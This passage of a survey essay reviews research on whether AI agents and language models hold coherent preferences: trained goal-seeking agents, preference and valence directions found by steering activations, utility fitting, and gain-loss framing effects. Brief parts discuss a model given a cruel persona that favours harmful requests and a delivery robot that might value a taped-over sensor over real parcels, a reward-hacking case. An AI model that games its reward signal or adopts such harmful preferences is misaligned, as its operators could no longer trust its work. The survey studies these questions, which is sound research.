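| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

In the third row, the agent already goes to red things when its second stage begins and is more than halfway to the target, so it has less to learn about crosses. The last two agents trained on the same two objects, but one values a red diamond at 1.15 and a red cross at 1.00, while the other values a red diamond at 1.00 and a red cross at 1.37. Both sets of preferences are consistent, and no axiom is a reason to prefer one set over the other.

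The full model, with 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents, has an error of 0.151. A version that uses only the last stage of training has an error of 0.204, so earlier training matters. A version that uses both stages but leaves out their order has an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order therefore explains only a small part of the differences between agents, although it has a strong effect when two goals share a feature.

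This evidence is causal because Brown and Young chose what each agent trained on. But they trained each agent only once, so some differences between agents may be due to chance. They also used only one kind of network, which earlier research had found tends to classify images by shape. Another kind might give color and shape different weights in its preference for a red cross, in which case an agent's values would depend on its design as well as its reward.

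### A preference direction in language models

Language models have no short list of colours and shapes, so researchers have looked for traces of preference inside them. At each layer, a model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A direction is a pattern across that list. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present as a single number. They can also add the pattern to the activations and see what changes, which is called steering. Measurement alone shows a correlation, while successful steering shows that adding the pattern can change what the model does.

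Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and had them choose which to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers estimated a utility for each task from the choices, then looked for a direction in the models' activations at the end of the request that predicted those utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers held out a whole topic for testing, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

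Gilg and colleagues tested whether such a direction only recognizes the subject of a task. As a control, they trained the same kind of predictor on a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text is about, and it predicted the utilities less well. They also changed the preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and the changes in score closely followed the changes in choice, with a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was 0.86 even for mathematics problems that happened to mention cheese. So a prompt can make a feature of an outcome affect a model's choices when it had little effect before.

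In a more drastic test, the researchers gave Gemma the persona of a man who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and had the model read a response that carried out each request. On average, Gemma's score for the harmful version was 4.52 lower than for the harmless one in its normal role as an assistant, but 1.15 higher in the cruel role. The text encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative. On Qwen, the preference direction's difference also shrank without changing sign.

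Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma by adding the direction to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other. As the strength went from −6 to +6 per cent of the usual size of the activations, the chance that Gemma chose the task with the added direction rose from about 1 to about 99 per cent. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Although the direction came from the assistant's choices, it also worked under six other personas, moving the average chance from about 5 to about 95 per cent. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but the effect is too large for that to matter much.

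These results complicate the claim that training fixes what an agent values. Training gave Gemma its default preferences and the ability to play other characters, but the prompt determined which preferences guided its choices. To list the outcomes that matter to such a model, we first have to say which character we mean. Characters also don't always share a direction that tracks their utilities. When the researchers trained a cruel character into Qwen's weights, a direction from the normal assistant barely tracked the new character's utilities (correlation −0.10), and a direction from the new character barely tracked the assistant's (0.05).

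### Preference training and the value axis

A direction can also track how well things are going. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for one in Qwen3-8B using 300 invented conversations. In each, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets only +1 or −1 in reply. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part, so the researchers could control when the player worked out the rule. To get the value axis, they took the first paragraph after that point and subtracted the average activations before the successful words from the average activations after them. The axis also very reliably separated the text before the successful words from the text after them with 25 new rules.

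On mathematics problems, scores along the axis were higher when the model judged its answer correct and fell sharply just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering showed that the link was causal. Pushing the activations up along the axis made the model reconsider less often and write shorter programs with fewer comments, and pushing them down had the opposite effects.

Jiang and colleagues then tested direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick its own favourite word from short lists. On new lists, the copies chose their favourite 88 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent before training. The researchers also put each word from a list into the model's answer and compared the scores. The favourite scored highest 21 per cent of the time before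 training, about the rate expected by chance, and 36.2 per cent afterwards. The rate rose for 44 of the 50 words.

As controls, the researchers used the other 49 favourites, which a given copy was not trained to prefer. In ordinary sentences, the trained word's score rose about 25 times as much as the control words' scores. As a side effect, a copy that had to use its favourite word in a program's variable names wrote fewer comments, as it did under upward steering. Control words made little difference, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it.

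Preference training therefore caused the shift in scores. But the axis doesn't seem to cause the model's choice of word. The copies chose the favourite in almost nine out of ten cases, but it had the highest score in only about a third. When Jiang and colleagues steered an option upwards along the axis where it appeared in the user's list, the original model did not choose it more often. Steering along another direction, derived by comparing the paragraph after the first +1 with the one before it, raised the rate at which the model chose the steered word from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an option is.

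### Hidden valence and the base model

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a model's choices respond to a good or bad state that has left no trace in the text. They compared activations for passages depicting states such as contentment and dread to find a direction for valence, which is how good or bad a state is. A model then wrote, without steering, six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone W6" and "Zone H0". The researchers had the model process the finished text again, steering it along this direction only during the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

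The conditions used identical words and differed only in the cache, which holds the results of earlier computation that the model uses to produce later words. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, positive steering raised the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1. Over 160 sessions, the odds rose steadily as the steering went from negative to positive.

Five of the seven models showed a robust effect, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The controls included 24 random directions of the same size and three directions for other contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor. In the five models, these contrasts had smaller effects than valence. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, so the steering had not just made one name more likely as an answer.

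Berg and Kaiser also compared four stages in the training of OLMo-2-32B, with 80 sessions at each stage. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It was still small after training on example answers and close to its final size after preference training with DPO. The valence direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.995 between any two stages (1 means identical directions). The base model therefore already had a representation of good and bad states, and preference training seems to have connected it to choice.

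The steering is causal evidence that the hidden state affects choice. The comparison between training stages is weaker evidence, because it follows only one model and doesn't show which part of the preference data made the difference. The base model also responded little to the visible descriptions of the zones, even when these were plainly pleasant or frightening. It may simply not have learned to use the preceding text when asked where to go next.

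A further experiment tested what the valence attached to. The researchers rewrote the passages so that a woman called Maya, rather than the model, visited the zones. In three models, steering her visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering the model's visits did, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. In a related test, steering her visits also shifted the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Maya's visits should have mattered less if the models had been ranking their own states. They seem instead to have treated the state as a property of the place, so that "Zone W6" was a better or worse outcome for anyone.

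Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B one tool for adjusting its own activations and another for clearing an adjustment, without telling it what the adjustment did. The model cleared strong negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with about 7 per cent for random directions and 4 to 5 per cent for positive steering. It applied positive steering to itself in 13.5 per cent of conversations, not significantly more than the 10 per cent among models that had not been steered. A reward-seeker with a delusion box would have applied positive steering far more often if it had worked out what the tool did.

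### Whether a direction represents an outcome

Each of these directions is somehow connected with choice, but a direction can predict or change a choice without representing an outcome. It might instead reflect the topic of a task, a decision the model already made, or the model's confidence in what it is doing. Jiang and colleagues' steering of the listed options revealed that the value axis reflects confidence.

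The simplest of these objections doesn't apply to the preference direction in Gemma, because its scores change with the persona even when the task stays the same. But when Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the activations, the model still made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. So amplifying the direction can control Gemma's choices, but Gemma doesn't need it to choose. On Qwen, the direction predicted choices even better than on Gemma, but steering with it moved them by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. The evidence that the direction guides Qwen's choices therefore remains correlational.

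The activations partly encode the decision itself. Gilg and colleagues copied the activations at the end of one prompt into another prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. At the most effective layers, this reversed the model's choice about 84 per cent of the time. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the choice still changed about 31 per cent of the time. In those cases the copied activations seem to have carried an instruction like "take the second one", regardless of the task.

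Even a direction that passed every such test would give only one number for each option. That number could be the option's utility, but it wouldn't show which features produced it. Suppose engineers found a preference direction in the delivery robot that gave high scores to every successful delivery. The robot might still value either parcels or sensor readings. To find out which, the engineers would have to separate the two, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, by comparing the score for a parcel at the door when the sensor has failed with the score for a strip of tape over the sensor.

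## Whether language models treat reworded outcomes as the same

A language model usually learns about outcomes by reading sentences. Two sentences can describe the same outcome, and most decision theorists think an agent should then value it equally under either description. Any experiment on a language model's preferences therefore depends on which sentences the researchers use and which of them they count as describing the same outcome.

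### Fitting a utility function to sentences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, listed 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order to estimate how often the model picked each one.

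They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because a model's answers can vary, each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 per cent and 1 into about 84 per cent. If a kayak has an average utility of 0.8 and ten dollars has an average of −0.2, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak over the money about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers tested the fitted utilities by using them to predict the model's choices between outcomes.

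They did this with 23 models and found that utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

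The researchers supplied the outcome space as a list of sentences, and the models chose between them. Suppose the list had included both "200 of the 600 people are saved" and "400 of the 600 people die", and a model gave the first a utility of 0.4 and the second −0.9. Its ranking could still be free of cycles, and its utilities could still predict every choice. We can fault this model only if we also assume that the two sentences describe the same event.

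One of the tests compared a broad description of an outcome with more specific ones. In the more capable models, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average utility of wins by the individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was. Jeffrey's theory requires the two to be equal. Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and reworded the question itself, and the utilities of the two models they checked hardly changed. But they didn't test whether describing the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain changed the utilities, and this is the rewording that most often changes people's choices.

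### Neutral answers and ladders

The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o seemed to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, two countries at a time. The model ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also found that 24 models, when asked about their preferences, answered "equal preference" or "depends" between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time if those options were available.

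These results undermine the claim that larger models have more complete preferences, because a forced choice produces an answer whether or not the model has a preference. The forced answers may still reflect preferences in some cases. A tie-breaking habit could explain a ranking of countries when the number of lives is equal, but it wouldn't explain saving one person rather than ten, because an agent indifferent to nationality should save the ten. The exchange rate comes from curves fitted to choices about different numbers of lives, so it also depends on how well those curves fit. GPT-4o may have learned that "no preference" is the proper answer to questions about nationality, without that answer governing its other choices.

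In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes, and tested whether preferences extend to new ones. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had another model write six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome good or bad and three with more. Each outcome and its variants formed a seven-step "ladder", and they compared every step with 30 other statements. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved A to A, it should prefer the improved A to B. So the model should choose a better step over B at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

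Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-step sequences never went down, even though the models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time. The test is strict, because a single drop from ten wins in twenty to nine counts as a failure. Most sequences did rise overall. Larger models didn't seem to do much better. Without reasoning before answering, GPT-5.4 Nano passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the larger Mini 54.1 per cent, and the full GPT-5.4 only 41.3 per cent. Reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

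The ladders also assume that their steps differ in only one respect that matters, as with sourings in money pumps. Ajayi and colleagues had a judge model check this and dropped the ladders that failed. On the remaining ladders, the models still passed much less often when the outcomes were about religion and personal freedom than when they were about life and species. The models may handle religion poorly, or they may be responding to differences between the steps that the ladders were meant to exclude.

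Models are also inconsistent when they put numbers on other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied judgements such as how much a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. In six models, no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

### Preferences that don't work as incentives

If a utility function describes what a model wants, the model might work harder for an outcome with a high utility. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about policies and about saving lives of different nationalities, religions and species. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out for testing.

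Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, supposedly for a competition. Under the terms in the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged the two entries without seeing the funding terms. Leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from chance.

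The models could have done better work. Entries written after an appeal to try hard beat ordinary entries 76.8 per cent of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" also helped. Promises had some effect too, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause.

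So these utilities summarise the models' choices between two sentences well, but they predict effort poorly. A behaviourist about preference can accept this, because choosing between two sentences and writing a good essay are different behaviours. A mentalist who expects the fitted utilities to explain what the model does in general will find it harder to accept. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but then it is odd that a harmful cause made their work worse.

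### Gains and losses

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested the rewording that *Utility Engineering* left out. Their four scenarios are modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, with a safe option that saves a third of 600 people or things and a risky one that saves all or none. They worded each scenario once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, such as "200 people are saved for certain" and "400 people will die for certain".

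Before choosing, a model could sometimes read up to four of seven cards with more detail about the options. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the gap between the two wordings in percentage points. (The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, two cards | Gap, four cards |
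|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The two wordings are about as close to equivalent as ordinary English allows. The risky option makes it fairly clear that anyone not saved dies, even though "200 people are saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400. The effect of the cards is harder to interpret. Most of them counted against the risky option, so a model may have chosen the safe one because of the cards' content, not because it recognized that the wordings were equivalent. The researchers also changed the format of the prompt when they added cards.

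These were older models, and all of them answered without reasoning first. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found two groups. Conversational models were very sensitive to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, more so than the 360 people who faced the same choices. Reasoning models were largely insensitive to the wording and usually chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning causes this difference. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, and its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the two groups may be less distinct on other choices.

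Wording also affects the advice models give. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models answered high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed in 32.41 per cent of 6,644 cases. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain" rather than between "yes" and "no".

### One vote in two wordings

The largest difference comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which tested 82 models on a voting problem in March 2026. Voters who choose A survive, while those who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. One version describes what will happen to "you", and the other describes what will happen to "everyone". The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first version and 68.8 per cent with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing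 B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it in 25 per cent of trials to 35 per cent.

Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent and support this with a table of survival outcomes, but the table includes several details missing from the prompts.

| | "You" version | "Everyone" version |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | every living human | not stated |
| Those who choose A | survive | survive if most choose B; otherwise only implied |
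| Those who choose B, if most choose A | die | die |
| Those who choose B, if most choose B | survival only implied | survive |
| An exact tie | no threat to those who choose B | not stated |

The tie hardly matters in a vote by all of humanity, and most readers would fill in the implied results correctly. The percentages also include refusals, but these don't explain the shift, since the figures without them are 4.5 and 76.5 per cent.

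A more serious problem is that each voter's fate depends on how the others vote, and the wording may be evidence of how they will vote. If the others read that everyone survives when most people choose B, more of them may choose B. A voter who is 99 per cent sure that most people will choose A faces a 99 per cent chance of death by choosing B. A voter who is 99 per cent sure that most will choose B faces a 1 per cent chance, and might accept it to help make sure nobody dies. These two voters could care about the same outcomes and reason equally well. The two versions can therefore justify different choices, even if they attach the same results to every possible set of votes. The gain and loss scenarios don't have this problem, because nobody else's choice affects the result.

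### Error, information or finer outcomes

When a model responds differently to two wordings of an outcome, it may have made a mistake, the wording may have given it additional information, or its preferences may depend on a difference the researchers left out.

The results for reasoning models are some evidence that responding to wording is a mistake rather than a preference. A model that works through the numbers may correct itself, as many people do with the disease problem. But training a model to reason could also change its preferences, and its choices alone might look the same in either case. The advice study reduced changes of recommendation from 34.20 to 6.68 per cent by restating all the probabilities in one standard form. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show why the recommendations changed, because a model that sees only one wording can't respond to a difference between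 two, whatever the cause.

Some of the changes in advice plausibly occur because the wording gives the model information about the person asking. Someone who asks about a 30 per cent chance that a treatment will fail may be more worried than someone who asks about a 70 per cent chance that it will work, and a good adviser might take that into account. One could test this explanation by telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording. If its advice then stopped changing with the wording, the model had probably been treating the wording as a clue about the person.

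If a model really has a finer outcome space, it should treat "200 saved" and "400 die" as different outcomes in other choices too. It should prefer one of them when offered both side by side with a neutral answer available, and it should respond to the difference in much the same way across scenarios. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives some evidence against this for a decision model called Jev. Jev chose the safe option in all but 15 of 2,000 trials, so its choices barely depended on the wording. But loss wording raised the probability it assigned to the risky option by about 34 percentage points in the original task, and lowered it by about 11 points in an edited version. A settled aversion to outcomes described as losses would presumably have moved the probability in the same direction both times.

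A theorist could still give every wording its own utility. Maurice could at least explain his extra outcomes by saying that he minded being a coward. It is hard to name anything that the extra outcomes would represent for a model whose response to a word reverses when the story changes.

### Testing the axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* tested directly whether models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often than models that didn't, and without further instructions they tended to choose the option with the highest average payoff. They still strongly preferred known chances to unknown ones, as Ellsberg did.

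The same researchers also tried to give the models emotions, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by steering the model's activations. Both methods made the models break the axioms slightly more often, but a prompt could change the models' choices drastically. When prompted to be afraid, the reasoning model Qwen3 almost never gambled, however good the odds, though an agent that never gambles can be perfectly consistent.

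Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the strength of preferences as well as their direction. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token it could write next. If the scores of the answers "A" and "B" are u(A) and u(B), then

odds of A over B = e^((u(A) − u(B)) / τ),

where τ is a setting called temperature that controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 2 makes the odds about 7.4 to 1. The researchers could therefore read the scores of open models directly and treat them as utilities. For closed models, they estimated the same quantities from repeated choices.

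Twelve models chose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive and continuous, and the models nearly always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects. All twelve were averse to risk, though to different degrees. The researchers could train an open model to have whatever level of risk aversion they chose, so training can set this part of a model's preferences.

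The models did worst on the two tests that changed only how the options appeared. One tested whether an investment kept the same value wherever it stood in the list, and the other tested whether the odds between two investments stayed the same when a clearly inferior third was added. The formula for the odds guarantees the second condition if the scores stay the same, but the model computes new scores for the longer list because it is a new prompt. These failures mostly affected how strongly a model preferred one investment, and changed its choice only when two investments were nearly equal.

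Whether an effect of position counts as inconsistency depends on how the researcher lists the outcomes. Buchanan and Foster count it as a failure to treat identical options alike. Mazeika and colleagues also found models that always answered "A", or always "B", whichever outcome came first, but they interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference when no neutral answer is available. Averaging the answers over both orders made their fitted utilities better at predicting choices. Both studies assume that "a kayak, listed first" is not an outcome in its own right. This is surely sensible, but the researchers assumed it before they collected any choices.

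### Penalizing incoherence

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes using representation theorems to evaluate models and perhaps to train them. A computer can check whether a model's answers satisfy a theorem's conditions without anyone supplying correct answers, and can turn the size of any violation into a penalty. Andrews describes three such penalties.

The first applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. Someone who bets half a dollar against each at the model's odds loses 20 cents on one bet and gains 30 cents on the other, for a profit of 10 cents whether or not it rains. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, here 0.1. It is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent.

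Another penalty covers spending. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bananas:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Model buys | Cost of its other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $8 |

On each day, the model could have bought the other day's basket and kept $2. It seems to prefer Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's basket on Tuesday, so no single utility function that values having more fruit explains both choices. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as one the model could afford but rejected only when it cost at most 80 per cent of the budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

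The third penalty tests beliefs and utilities together. In this version, tickets that pay a dollar if it rains replace the apples, and tickets that pay a dollar if it stays dry replace the bananas. A cautious investor who buys more dry tickets than rain tickets when the dry tickets cost twice as much must think dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. By the same reasoning, the investor's Tuesday choice requires thinking rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

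A developer could generate many such problems, have the model answer them, and use the penalties in training to make it more consistent. Andrews warns that this wouldn't make the model's aims good. A model with no violations has beliefs and a utility function, but both could be arbitrary or terrible. For example, a model that always spends its whole budget on apples would pass the spending test perfectly.

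The method also requires someone to decide when two problems are the same. Andrews suggests writing the formal problem first, with its goods, prices and states, and then describing it in several ways. If the model's answers to these descriptions conflict, that counts as a violation. But Andrews would test consistency only within a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same answers in different roles. It is reasonable to let answers vary with the role but not with the wording, but neither decision follows from the theorems, which apply to whatever list of problems the developer writes.

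Mistakes in that list would affect what the model learns. If a developer treated the two versions of the voting problem as paraphrases, the penalty would push a model to vote the same way in both, and so to ignore what the wording might reveal about other voters. For the delivery robot, a developer might mistakenly treat "the parcel is at the door" and "the door sensor reports a parcel" as two descriptions of a delivery. Training would then penalize the robot as inconsistent if it preferred a real parcel to a strip of tape over the sensor.
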